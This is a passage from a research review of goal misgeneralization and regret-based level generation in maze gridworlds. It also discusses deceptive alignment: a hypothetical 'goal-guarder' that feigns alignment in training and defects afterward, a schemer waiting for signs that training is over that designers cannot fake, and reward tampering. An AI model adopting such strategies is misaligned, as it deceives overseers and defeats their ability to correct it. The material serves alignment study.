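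A smaller experiment tested whether the distinguishing levels have to cover every case. During training, the generator placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, but during testing the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods again increased the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to pursue cheese throughout the maze. Domain randomization did badly at every region size tested.

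### Why the estimate failed in Keys and Chests

ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests when it used the best-so-far estimator, but it succeeded with the exact estimator. The failure therefore came from the regret estimate, not from training on high-regret levels.

The best-so-far estimator gives a level positive regret only if the agent has at some point done better there than it does now. Suppose a level has three chests, worth nearly 3 points together, and the mouse wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one of them. Its best return and its latest average are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0, although its true regret is about 2.

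Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the estimate of the best possible return stays too low in the distinguishing levels because chests are scarce there, so the agent is unlikely to open many of them by chance. Lucky results are more common in the ordinary levels, which have ten chests. The estimator is therefore biased against the levels that the adversary needs. In the cheese games, the agent apparently found the cheese by chance often enough for the estimator to work.

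ACCEL suffered more from this bias than prioritized level replay did, probably because it can also copy the levels that the estimator wrongly favours, which makes it better at maximizing a bad estimate. A better adversary therefore helps only if it maximizes something close to true regret. This complicates the researchers' suggestion that regret-based training should improve as AI systems become more capable and therefore better adversaries.

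The researchers suggest two possible fixes: training a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, and using the predictions of a value network, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. PAIRED already does something like the first by comparing two agents. But if both agents learn the same proxy goal, they will fail in the same levels, so the gap between their returns will be close to zero.

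### Stagnation is a different problem

Regret-based training can also fail even when its estimates are perfect, as it did with the T-mazes and the lever game. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation, because the agent stops learning while it could still improve in other levels.

They also demonstrated it in a game where the agent receives one observation and takes one action. When every level had its own observation, training on high-regret levels reduced regret to zero on all of them. When pairs of levels shared an observation but required different actions, the adversary soon chose only the levels with the highest regret, and the agent never reached the lowest possible regret on the others.

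Stagnation cannot explain the result in Keys and Chests. The mouse sees the whole map there, so in principle it can bring its regret to zero in every level, and exact regret estimates solved the problem. The two failures therefore need different fixes. Beukman and colleagues' method of removing levels in stages addresses regret that the agent cannot reduce, but it does not help when the adversary misses regret that the agent could reduce. They tested only the method's effect on capability.

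### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

Poor regret estimates are a wider problem for these methods. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimators. One of them, Maximum Monte Carlo, closely resembles the best-so-far estimator:

MaxMC = average over time steps t of [highest return ever obtained in the level − V̂(o_t)],

where V̂(o_t) is the value network's prediction of future reward from what the agent observes at step t. The other, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the network's predictions and counts any shortfall as zero.

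In a simulated robot navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues compared these scores with how often the agent solved each level. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although a measure of regret should fall as the agent succeeds more often. Positive value loss was very noisy and often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. As a result, the agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. The average success rate was 84% on the levels that prioritized level replay stored using Maximum Monte Carlo, and 97% on the levels that ACCEL stored.

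The researchers suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. If so, the finding may apply less to the maze experiments, where the mouse sees everything and the best-so-far estimator uses measured returns instead of predicted ones.

Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, then

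learnability = p(1 − p).

The learnability score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time, and it is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The formula can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − p. Their algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest scores. It applies only where the environment is deterministic and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

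In robot navigation and two kinds of grid world, the algorithm's agents did better on their worst solvable levels than agents trained with domain randomization or prioritized level replay did on theirs. The algorithm also beat ACCEL wherever ACCEL could be used. In single-robot navigation, exact regret did about as well as learnability when training used only solvable levels. This agrees with the result in Keys and Chests, where exact regret also succeeded and the approximation failed.

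These tests measured capability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one has studied how learnability affects goal misgeneralization, and say it might help to the extent that it selects distinguishing levels. The formula gives some reason to doubt that it would. The table compares the scores for a level worth 1 point, ignoring discounting.

| How often the agent reaches the cheese | Exact regret | Best-so-far estimate | Learnability |
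|---|---|---|---|
| Never, though it is reachable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 98% of the time | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Never, because it is unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that firmly pursues a proxy might reach the cheese in only 2% of its attempts at a distinguishing level. Exact regret would rank this level near the top, but learnability would rank it far below a maze the agent solves half the time, and no higher than one it has almost mastered. If the agent never reaches the cheese, learnability and the best-so-far estimate both give the level the same score as an unsolvable one. An agent completely committed to its proxy is therefore the hardest to correct with either score.

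### Estimating regret from missed opportunities

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage, which is meant to identify difficult levels from what happens during an episode as well as from its result. It finds moments when the agent's prospects were better than the outcome that followed.

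Take a stretch of n steps that starts at time t. After k of these steps, one can estimate the return from t onwards as

E_k = discounted reward collected in the first k steps + γ^k × V̂(s_(t+k)),

where V̂(s_(t+k)) is the value network's prediction for the state the agent has reached. The regret estimate for the stretch is the best of these estimates minus the last one:

G = max(E_0, E_1, …, E_n) − E_n.

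For example, suppose the estimate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 when the agent comes close to the goal, and falls to 0.1 after it wanders off. The regret for the stretch is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The full method takes a weighted average over stretches of different lengths and then averages over all starting times. It sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level, because a value network that overestimates could otherwise give high scores to unsolvable levels.

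Mead and colleagues tested this in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore the key and walk to the goal, but in a small share, the door blocks the only path. Like distinguishing levels, these mazes are rare and require different behaviour. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with either of the usual estimators, and Sampling For Learnability also did poorly. With the new estimator, prioritized level replay outperformed all existing methods.

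Both the locked-door mazes and Keys and Chests have rare levels that the usual estimators miss, but the agents failed in different ways. In the mazes, they had not learned to use keys when they needed them, which is a failure of capability, whereas in Keys and Chests they collected keys too eagerly. Mead and colleagues tested only capability, so it is still unknown whether their estimator would fix the failure in Keys and Chests.

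A proxy goal creates two problems for the estimator. First, a rule gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, with the same effect as in the table above. Second, the estimate depends on the value network's predictions reflecting missed opportunities. The CoinRun agent's value estimates did not respond to the coin. If a mouse's value network treats cheese the same way, its predictions will not rise as the mouse approaches the cheese or fall as it runs past. The estimator would then register no loss, because the value network has learned the same proxy as the policy.

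Mead and colleagues also try to avoid waiting for a random generator to produce useful levels. Their generator, DEGen, is a trained agent that builds each maze piece by piece as the other agent explores, so it can receive a reward for each piece instead of a single score for the finished maze. It outperformed all the other methods in the locked-door mazes, and its lead grew when the training mazes became larger and random generation produced fewer useful ones. Training took about four times as long as with prioritized level replay or ACCEL.

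DEGen relies on the agent seeing only part of the maze at a time, so it would not work unchanged in the three grid worlds, where the mouse sees the whole map from the start. Hiding part of the map would make DEGen usable, but it could also introduce regret that the agent cannot reduce, which risks stagnation.

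## Which goals the regret guarantee cannot tell apart

If a future method overcame these problems, the adversary would find every level where the agent does worse than it could, and training would reduce the agent's regret to zero. The mouse would then take a shortest path to any cheese it could reach, but we still would not know why.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat two agents that always act with the same probabilities as the same policy, whatever happens inside them, so the two have the same regret. By Theorem 2, low worst-case regret implies low regret on any mix of the same levels. This guarantee therefore concerns only what the agents do.

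Hubinger and colleagues give an example of two goals that produce the same behaviour. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values lamp light and one that values button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so training that rewards lamp light rewards them equally. The reward arrives only after the delay, so it must come from the lamp, but training that compares agents only by their behaviour cannot use this clue.

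### Three agents in the cheese maze

Imagine three agents in Cheese in the Corner, all far more sophisticated than the small networks in the experiments:

- The cheese-seeker wants to reach the cheese.
- The reward-seeker wants the highest possible reward in the current episode and knows that cheese earns it.
- The goal-guarder wants to reach the top left corner in as many episodes as possible, including those after training. It expects training to change this aim if it earns too little reward, so for now it collects the cheese.

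All three can take the same shortest path in every maze and so have zero regret wherever the cheese is. The goal-guarder has the same goal as a mouse that just runs to the corner, but moving the cheese gives that mouse high regret and doesn't change the goal-guarder's.

Hubinger and colleagues call the goal-guarder's strategy deceptive alignment, and they use a three-by-three grid to show how it could benefit the agent. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

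This agent knows when training ends. Hubinger and colleagues add that an agent that cannot tell which episode it is in may still do best by going to B at random with a probability above one half. Minimax regret would rule out the randomizing agent, because its visits to B lower its return in training, but not an agent that waits for evidence that training is over.

That evidence has to be something that no training level contained, such as a later date. If the levels included everything the agent could ever observe, a policy that collects the cheese in all of them would keep doing so after training. The goal-guarder would therefore defect only outside the set of levels, which would not contradict Theorem 2.

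### Situations in which they would behave differently

The table describes three situations that ordinary mazes do not include.

| Situation | Cheese-seeker | Reward-seeker | Goal-guarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can write its own score, which determines its reward | Goes to the cheese | Writes the highest score it can | Does whatever it expects will protect its aim |
| The agent has good evidence that avoiding the cheese earns reward in this episode | Goes to the cheese | Avoids the cheese | Avoids the cheese if it expects training to continue |
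| The agent has good evidence that training is over, but cheese still earns reward | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner |

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls tests like those in the first two rows honest tests because the agent's options are what they appear to be, and the designers try to arrange them so that the agent does best by revealing its goal. A trap, by contrast, deceives the agent, for instance about whether it has a chance to escape, and a capable agent may see through it. An honest test should work well on a reward-seeker, which wants only reward in the current episode, because the designers can offer it that reward.

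Honest tests are much less reliable for an agent like the goal-guarder. The designers do not know what it wants, so they do not know what to offer. Even if they guess correctly, it may wait because it expects to get more later. A mouse that leaves its score alone could therefore be a cheese-seeker or a cautious goal-guarder. Carlsmith also warns against simply training away whatever bad behaviour a test reveals, since a reward-seeker might learn to tamper with its reward only when it thinks nobody will find out.

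To test for the behaviour in the third row, designers would have to make training look like deployment. Hubinger and colleagues list many differences between the two that an agent might notice, including the move from a simulator to the real world, a longer memory and better opportunities to act against its programmers. They argue that removing every difference would mean never giving the system a new kind of problem, which would make it much less useful. An agent could also wait for a sign its designers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

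### What the guarantee assumes about levels and rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels, which is reasonable for moved cheese. They acknowledge that other methods may be needed if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and mention research in which an agent asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

This assumption fails for a more basic reason with the goal-guarder, which defects when no further training will follow. No training level can meet that condition, although one can imitate its signs.

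They also assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in levels that distinguish it from a proxy, though they note that in practice the reward may be wrong in these unusual levels. Minimax regret addresses goal misgeneralization, but it relies on the designers having avoided what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which an agent exploits an unforeseen flaw in the reward.

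Suppose the score determines the reward, and one maze has a switch that sets the score to 10, while the cheese is worth 1 as usual. The reward-seeker presses the switch and has zero regret, while the cheese-seeker has a regret of about 9. Minimax regret would then exclude the cheese-seeker and keep the reward-seeker. Theorem 2 would still hold, but for the reward recorded in training rather than the one the designers intended.

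If the designers notice the flaw and make the switch worthless, a reward-seeker that knows this goes back to collecting cheese, and both agents again have zero regret. A reward-seeker that is wrong about what earns reward will lose some return, so regret can penalize its mistakes. But a reward-seeker that always knows what earns reward and can get it won't have high regret on any set of levels.

### How regret estimates could favour faulty levels

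A search for high regret could also draw training towards levels where the reward is faulty. This is an inference from the formula for the best-so-far estimator, which uses the highest return the agent has obtained in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the estimator on levels with a faulty reward.

Suppose the mouse normally collects the cheese in the maze with the switch, for a return of about 1, but once presses the switch by accident and gets 10. The estimated regret becomes 10 − 1 = 9. It can never exceed 1 in a cheese maze with a correct reward, so prioritized level replay would rank this maze above all of those. ACCEL could also fill its stock with altered copies of the maze if the agent had found the switch in them too. The original maze would keep its high score until the agent learned to press the switch regularly.

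With the exact estimator, the outcome depends on what the solver calculates. The solver for the cheese games counts only the cheese, so it would calculate a best possible return of at most 1. The estimated regret for the maze with the switch would then be near zero while the mouse collected the cheese, and negative once it used the switch. A solver that searched for the highest recorded reward would instead find the switch before the mouse did. The existing solver protects against the exploit only because its programmers built the true goal into it.

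Even if training did concentrate on such levels, the mouse might learn only to press switches, which is a local skill rather than reward-seeking.

### Two ways for a model to take in the training objective

The three agents all act on what training rewards, but they represent it in different ways. Hubinger and colleagues think that a model that searches for good actions will plausibly have to represent the training objective fully after enough training in sufficiently diverse environments. They describe two ways this could happen. In internalization, training adjusts the model's own goal until it matches the objective. In modelling, the model learns what the objective is as a fact about its situation, and its own goal may remain different. The cheese-seeker has internalized the objective, while the goal-guarder has only modelled it.

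Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for a model to behave like the goal-guarder. Its goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters, it must know that training selects for a particular objective and have some idea what that objective is, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A model might learn what it needs to know gradually, since each piece of information about the objective can improve its score. It might also work out its situation from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI systems.

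At first, such a model may serve its own goal and the training objective at once. This costs it some reward, so training still puts pressure on its goal. As training continues on diverse tasks and the model becomes more competent, Hubinger and colleagues expect this compromise to break down in one of three ways:

- Training changes the model's goal to match the objective, which is internalization.
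- The model pursues the objective fully, but only as a means of protecting its own goal.
- The model's goal comes to point to whatever it has learned about the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment.

If the model only protects its own goal, that goal has almost no influence on its behaviour in training, so training does little to change it. Hubinger and colleagues say that the goal may then "crystallize", changing only through random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster computation.

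An adversary that searches for high regret would probably shorten the compromise stage, because it would find levels where the two goals conflict and the model loses reward. But regret can fall to zero under all three outcomes, so the regret objective does not favour any of them.

Other features of training might favor one goal over another. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more goals fit the training data by coincidence than match the objective everywhere, so training is likely to produce a wrong one. A model may also learn about the objective faster than training can change its goal, especially if it can remember earlier episodes. But a deceptive model must use computation to work out the objective and watch for chances to defect. This leaves less for the task itself, although the difference could be small on complex tasks. In the maze, regret depends on the number of steps the mouse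 takes, so extra computation doesn't increase regret unless it leads to worse moves. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative and offer no experiments to support it.

They also discuss adversarial training, which samples environments from a very wide distribution to expose wrong goals. For every wrong goal that is easier to learn than the right one, training would need a situation where the two conflict and pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. If the easier goals are those with shorter descriptions, their number grows exponentially with the length of the right goal's description. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe could have about a million shorter alternatives. A single maze may expose many of them at once, so training would not necessarily need a million mazes. But until training finds the situations it needs, the model may still have a wrong goal and may learn enough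 about its training to start protecting that goal.

### Carlsmith's classes of model

Carlsmith sorts the goal-directed models that training might produce into four classes. He defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. The table adds what near-zero regret implies for each class.

| Class | What the model pursues | Example in the maze | Does near-zero regret exclude it? |
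|---|---|---|---|
| Training saint | What training rewards | Cheese-seeker | No |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something else, without aiming at reward | Mouse that runs to the corner | Yes, if the set includes levels where this costs return |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in the episode, for its own sake | Reward-seeker | No |
| Schemer | Reward in the episode, as a way to gain power later | Goal-guarder, if it wants the power to pursue its aim | No |

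In Carlsmith's example of misgeneralization, a model is rewarded for getting gold coins but learns to want anything made of gold, because coins were the only gold objects in training. If gold cupcakes are easier to get than coins, the model takes the cupcakes and earns less reward. An adversary that can add gold cupcakes to a level would find high regret there.

Real models may mix these motives. The classes also do not exactly match the three outcomes that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Carlsmith points out that if training rewards gold coins, those outcomes leave no obvious place for a model that wants the reward itself. He reports that Hubinger replied that he cares most about the case of training on human approval, where the most plausible kind of reward-maximizer is a model whose goal points to its concept of human approval.

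The last two classes require more than the mice in the experiments have. A schemer needs to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that earning reward now will bring it or other AI systems more power later. Carlsmith considers whether advanced models would meet these conditions. His gut estimate is about a 25% chance of substantial scheming for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human-level, understands its situation, and is trained with standard methods on diverse, long tasks.

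He also doubts that goal-guarding would work as well as the idea of crystallization suggests. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts behaving well, and this may change its goal too, especially if its goals and skills are tangled together. A schemer's goal might also drift if many different goals would motivate the same good behaviour. A model that foresaw these changes would have less reason to scheme.

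The timing of varied levels also matters. Before a model understands its training, it has no reason to hide a long-term goal. If the goal leads it to give up reward in the current episode, training penalizes it, and Carlsmith suggests using adversarial training to look for such cases. In the maze, an adversary could move the cheese while the future goal-guarder still runs openly to the corner. Varied levels might therefore remove the corner aim if they arrive early enough, but they would have no effect once the agent had learned to hide it. Early variety would not protect against a reward-seeker in the same way, because its aim does not require it to give up any reward.

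### Giving the agent extra powers

*Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, would widen the range of situations the agent encounters by temporarily giving it more power. In a grid world where the goal is to collect a coin, the agent might sometimes be able to move the coin, teleport, walk through walls or rewrite any square. The proposal also encourages the agent to explore states where it is unsure whether it will receive reward. An agent that had trained only with yellow coins might create yellow lines and red coins, and learn from the reward that coins matter, whatever their colour.

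The proposal aims to correct an agent that has come to value a step that was useful in many environments, or that has learned to pursue something that merely correlated with the goal in training. Keys and Chests shows how extra powers could help with both mistakes. If the mouse could sometimes open chests without keys, collecting keys in those cases would only waste time, and an agent that valued them would lose reward. The powers would also give the agent some experience of being more capable, so a later increase in its abilities would be less of a change.

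*Inner Alignment via Superpowers* proposes experiments but reports no results. One commenter noted that designers could make the same changes at random instead of letting the agent choose them. The proposers agreed that this was true for agents that do not plan with a model of the world, but they expected that letting the agent find its own difficult cases would scale better. Another objection was that an agent able to move the coin to itself would never learn to reach it in the ordinary way. The agent might also learn when to use its powers without learning which outcomes to seek. Episodes without powers would give the agent practice at reaching the coin, but good behaviour with limited powers might still not carry over to a far more capable agent.

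Extra powers could distinguish the cheese-seeker from a mouse that openly prefers the corner, since the cheese-seeker would bring the cheese closer and the mouse would teleport to the corner. They would not distinguish the three agents from one another as long as the reward was correct. The reward-seeker and the goal-guarder would also use their powers to get the cheese, the first to earn reward and the second to protect its aim. A power to rewrite the score would tempt the reward-seeker, but training would reinforce the tampering if the altered score counted as reward. If a separate, secure record determined the reward, a reward-seeker that knew this would leave the score alone. The researchers who proposed the extra powers accept that if a proxy earns full reward under every power, there is a problem with the reward itself.

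A more ambitious version is meant for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. The agent would rewrite its model to show its perfect world, and training would reward it for how closely the result matched a world in which it had achieved the true goal. This might reveal the aim of an agent that did not understand the exercise. But the agent would be rewarded for this output too, so the reward-seeker and the goal-guarder would both have reason to show a mouse with its cheese.

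More varied levels, with or without extra powers, can therefore remove goals that reduce reward somewhere in training, but they remove none of the three agents' motives. Whether variety also makes reward-seeking or goal-guarding more likely depends on which of the remaining agents training tends to produce, and the regret guarantee has no bearing on that.

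## Why breadth favours agents that search while they act

A mouse that finds the cheese in every maze could rely on learned reactions or work out a route each time. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour agents that search for a solution as they act, because preparing good reactions to every situation in advance becomes impractical. Separate theorems show that an agent that does well across enough situations or goals must have learned how its environment works.

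### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a trained program has nothing left to work out during the game. Chess and Go have too many positions for a few simple rules to cover. The best programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 searched through possible moves as they played. Programmers had written that search by hand, but a network trained to play well without it might have to learn to do a similar search itself.

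Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They suppose that reaching any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Those bits can come from training, which tunes the agent's reactions, or from the trained agent's own search while it acts.

Suppose an environment consists of N instances, such as mazes, and each needs a completely different policy. Training provides P bits in total, roughly in proportion to its length. Building a model that can do x bits of search of its own uses up f(x) of them. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which has to be divided among the N instances. Each instance therefore receives

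(P − f(x))/N + x.

The last term is not divided by N because the agent can direct all of its search at whichever instance it is in. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x that maximizes this total, with f(x) no larger than P.

One more bit of search adds 1 to the total for every instance. It costs about f′(x) bits of training, where f′(x) is the rate at which the cost rises, and those bits would otherwise have added f′(x)/N to each instance. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is smaller than N. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the best amount:

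1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x) = N.

This is a maximum if each further bit of search takes more effort to build than the one before. A larger N then leads to a larger x.

Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers, so this example uses P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x². Then f′(x) = 20x, so the best amount of search is x = N/20. x cannot exceed 10, because building 10 bits of search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Search (x) | Cost of building it | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with tuning alone |
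|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With 20 instances, search improves the total by only 1%. With 200, each instance gets 10 bits, all from search, instead of the 5 that tuning alone would provide. The total still falls as the number of instances rises from 20 to 200. Breadth makes search a better use of a fixed training budget, but it doesn't make the agent better at any one maze.

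Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A plant's responses come almost entirely from natural selection and have to work across a wide range of conditions, so they are simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out what to do from what it perceives, even in conditions its ancestors never met.

### If the instances have something in common

Most of the argument depends on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. But real mazes have a lot in common. For example, turning back at dead ends helps in all of them.

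To allow for this in the model, suppose 5% of the tuning produces habits that help in every instance, while the other 95% is divided as before. A bit of tuning is then worth 0.05 + 0.95/N to each instance, instead of 1/N. With 200 instances, this is about eleven times as much as before, so the small overlap between instances reduces the best amount of search from 10 bits to about 0.9. The best amount never rises above 1 bit, however large N becomes.

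N is also vague, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, because one can divide an environment into instances at different levels. One environment might always have the same broad features but random details, while another might have two very different kinds of instance, with little variation within each kind. They suggest changing the diversity at one level while holding the others fixed, which makes comparisons possible but gives no value of N for a real training environment.

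### If search costs more in varied environments

The model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by arguing that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same wherever it is applied, though they accept that f(x) will depend somewhat on the environment.

A route planner needs a model of what each move does. It can learn this once if all the mazes share the same rules of movement, but if each maze has its own rules, it has to learn more as the number of mazes grows. Suppose x bits of search then use f(x) = 0.1Nx² of the budget, which equals the earlier 10x² when N is 100. Then f′(x) = 0.2Nx, and setting this equal to N gives x = 5 for any N up to 400. Above 400 instances, the budget no longer covers 5 bits of search, so x falls. Search is still useful, but greater variety no longer leads to more of it.

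The argument is therefore strongest when environments differ too much in their details for prepared reactions to carry over, but share the same rules, so that one search procedure works in all of them.

Training also has to be able to find the search procedure. Learning algorithms usually change a network in small steps that each improve its performance, and a search procedure may be of little use until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. One way to represent it is to add a fixed requirement of 250 bits before the agent can do any search. In the example, search then becomes worthwhile only with more than 100 instances. Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that training can meet this requirement before search brings any benefit.

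### Search as a short description

Hubinger and colleagues give a second argument, based on how complicated a policy is to describe. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple solutions, partly because designers penalize complexity and partly because neural networks are more likely to fit simple functions. A search procedure can be a short description of a very complicated policy, because the network stores a method for finding what to do instead of storing what to do in every position.

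A strong enough preference for short descriptions could favour search even in a single maze. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two ways on from each, a list of turns takes up to 1,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might be shorter, in which case the preference would favour the program. Training on more mazes strengthens this effect, because ten such mazes need ten lists but only one program.

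The argument requires the task to have some structure that a short program can use. It doesn't apply to a classifier trained on random noise, an example from Hubinger and colleagues, because noise has no structure to compress. The argument also depends on how the learning algorithm measures simplicity. Evolution specifies a brain through a limited amount of DNA, which forces some compression, whereas deep learning sets each of a network's parameters directly.

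### Transformers trained on many small tasks

Experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provide a partial test of both arguments. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a fixed number of prediction tasks. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of several urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and the model had to predict the next ball. The model could either memorize the urns and work out which one the balls came from, or estimate the mix from the balls drawn so far. The second strategy would also work for an urn it had never seen.

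Models trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorized them, while models trained on many used the general method. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and a classification task. The researchers explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity: memorizing gives better predictions on the training tasks, but needs a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows.

With an intermediate number of tasks, models first learned the general method, then switched to memorizing as training continued. The toy model behaves similarly. If P rises from 1,000 to 10,000 with 100 instances, the best amount of search stays at 5 bits, but tuning rises from 7.5 to 97.5 bits per instance, so search's share of the total falls from 40% to about 5%.

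A model can need many training tasks before it can solve new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that models trained on up to about 64 regression tasks could not solve new ones. In small transformers, the learning curves began to resemble those for unlimited tasks at roughly 2,900 tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some level of task diversity, a model never goes back to memorizing, and estimates that level at about 7,000 tasks in the setting it studies.

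*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also appears when the training tasks share structure. This suggests that the assumption of completely distinct instances is stricter than necessary, at least for these prediction tasks.

However, compression may not be the cause. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer and attributed the change to the relative speeds at which its memorizing and generalizing parts learn. They found that a limited capacity to memorize did not explain the change.

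These models all make predictions, and none pursues a goal. Estimating the mix in an urn mostly involves counting, which is not search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The experiments support the idea that breadth favours working out an answer at run time over storing it, but the method a network learns may be much simpler than search.

### Limits on computation at run time

An agent can only search as much as its network and time allow. Suppose these limit it to 3 bits in the example with 200 instances. Building that much search takes 90 bits and leaves 4.55 bits of tuning per instance, for a total of 7.55 bits. This is still more than the 5 bits from tuning alone, but most of the optimization now comes from training.

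Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push agents away from searching while they act, because training would then prepare more of the answers in advance. A preference for short descriptions pushes towards search instead. They also speculate that a Boolean circuit, which is a network of elementary logical operations, cannot itself be an optimizer if it is the smallest or the shallowest circuit that solves a problem.

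The system's design also affects whether an agent learns to search. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which makes search easier. Designers could write a search procedure into the system, which would reduce the benefit of learning another one.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour proxy goals in any agent that does search, because a proxy saves computation. The penalty might therefore produce fewer searching agents but give a larger share of them the wrong goal.

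### Restricting the tasks

If breadth encourages search, developers could discourage search by training each system on a narrow range of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together provide the abilities of one general system. They also suggest that tasks requiring a model of human behaviour are more likely to produce search. People often act as optimizers, so a system that can reason about them may be able to use the same kind of reasoning to make its own decisions.

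The toy model also suggests that narrow systems could need more training in total to do as well as a general one. Suppose developers replace one system for 200 instances with ten systems for 20 instances each. If they divide the same 1,000 bits of training equally, each system gets 100. The best amount of search is then 1 bit, and the total per instance is 90/20 + 1 = 5.5 bits, compared with 10 for the general system. Giving each narrow system the full 1,000 bits would raise its total to 50.5 bits per instance, but would take ten times as much training overall. A developer with a limited training budget would therefore have a reason to prefer the general system.

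Restricting the range of training environments may not prevent search either. By the compression argument, a single complicated maze could be enough to produce it. Narrow training can also leave out the levels that would remove a proxy goal by distinguishing it from the intended one, so it may reduce the risk from search while increasing the risk of proxy goals.

### What an agent must learn to cope with many changes

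Search is useful only if the agent can predict what its actions will lead to. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Google DeepMind researchers Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with a fixed goal and low regret across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something about how that environment works.

In this setup, an environment is a set of variables that influence one another. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. A change can also be a mixture of several interventions, each happening with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred and must choose well without further training.

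Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible after every mixture of local interventions, one can calculate an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model covers the variables that influence the agent's utility, including ones the agent cannot observe. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow at most in proportion to δ, though it may miss weak causal links.

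The proof uses the mixtures of environment changes at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient or not. Treating is known to be better by 2 points after one change to the ward, while not treating is better by an unknown amount u after another. If the doctor's best decision switches when the first change has a probability of 60% and the second 40%, the two options are equally good at that point, so 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × u and u = 3. Enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model.

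Several assumptions carry the result:

- The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could always do the same thing.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This holds for classifying images but not for walking through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can do without this assumption.
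- The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable influences the outcome without ever changing its expected value.

### What an agent must learn to achieve many goals

The second result covers agents whose actions do change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, or achieving either of two such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

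Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

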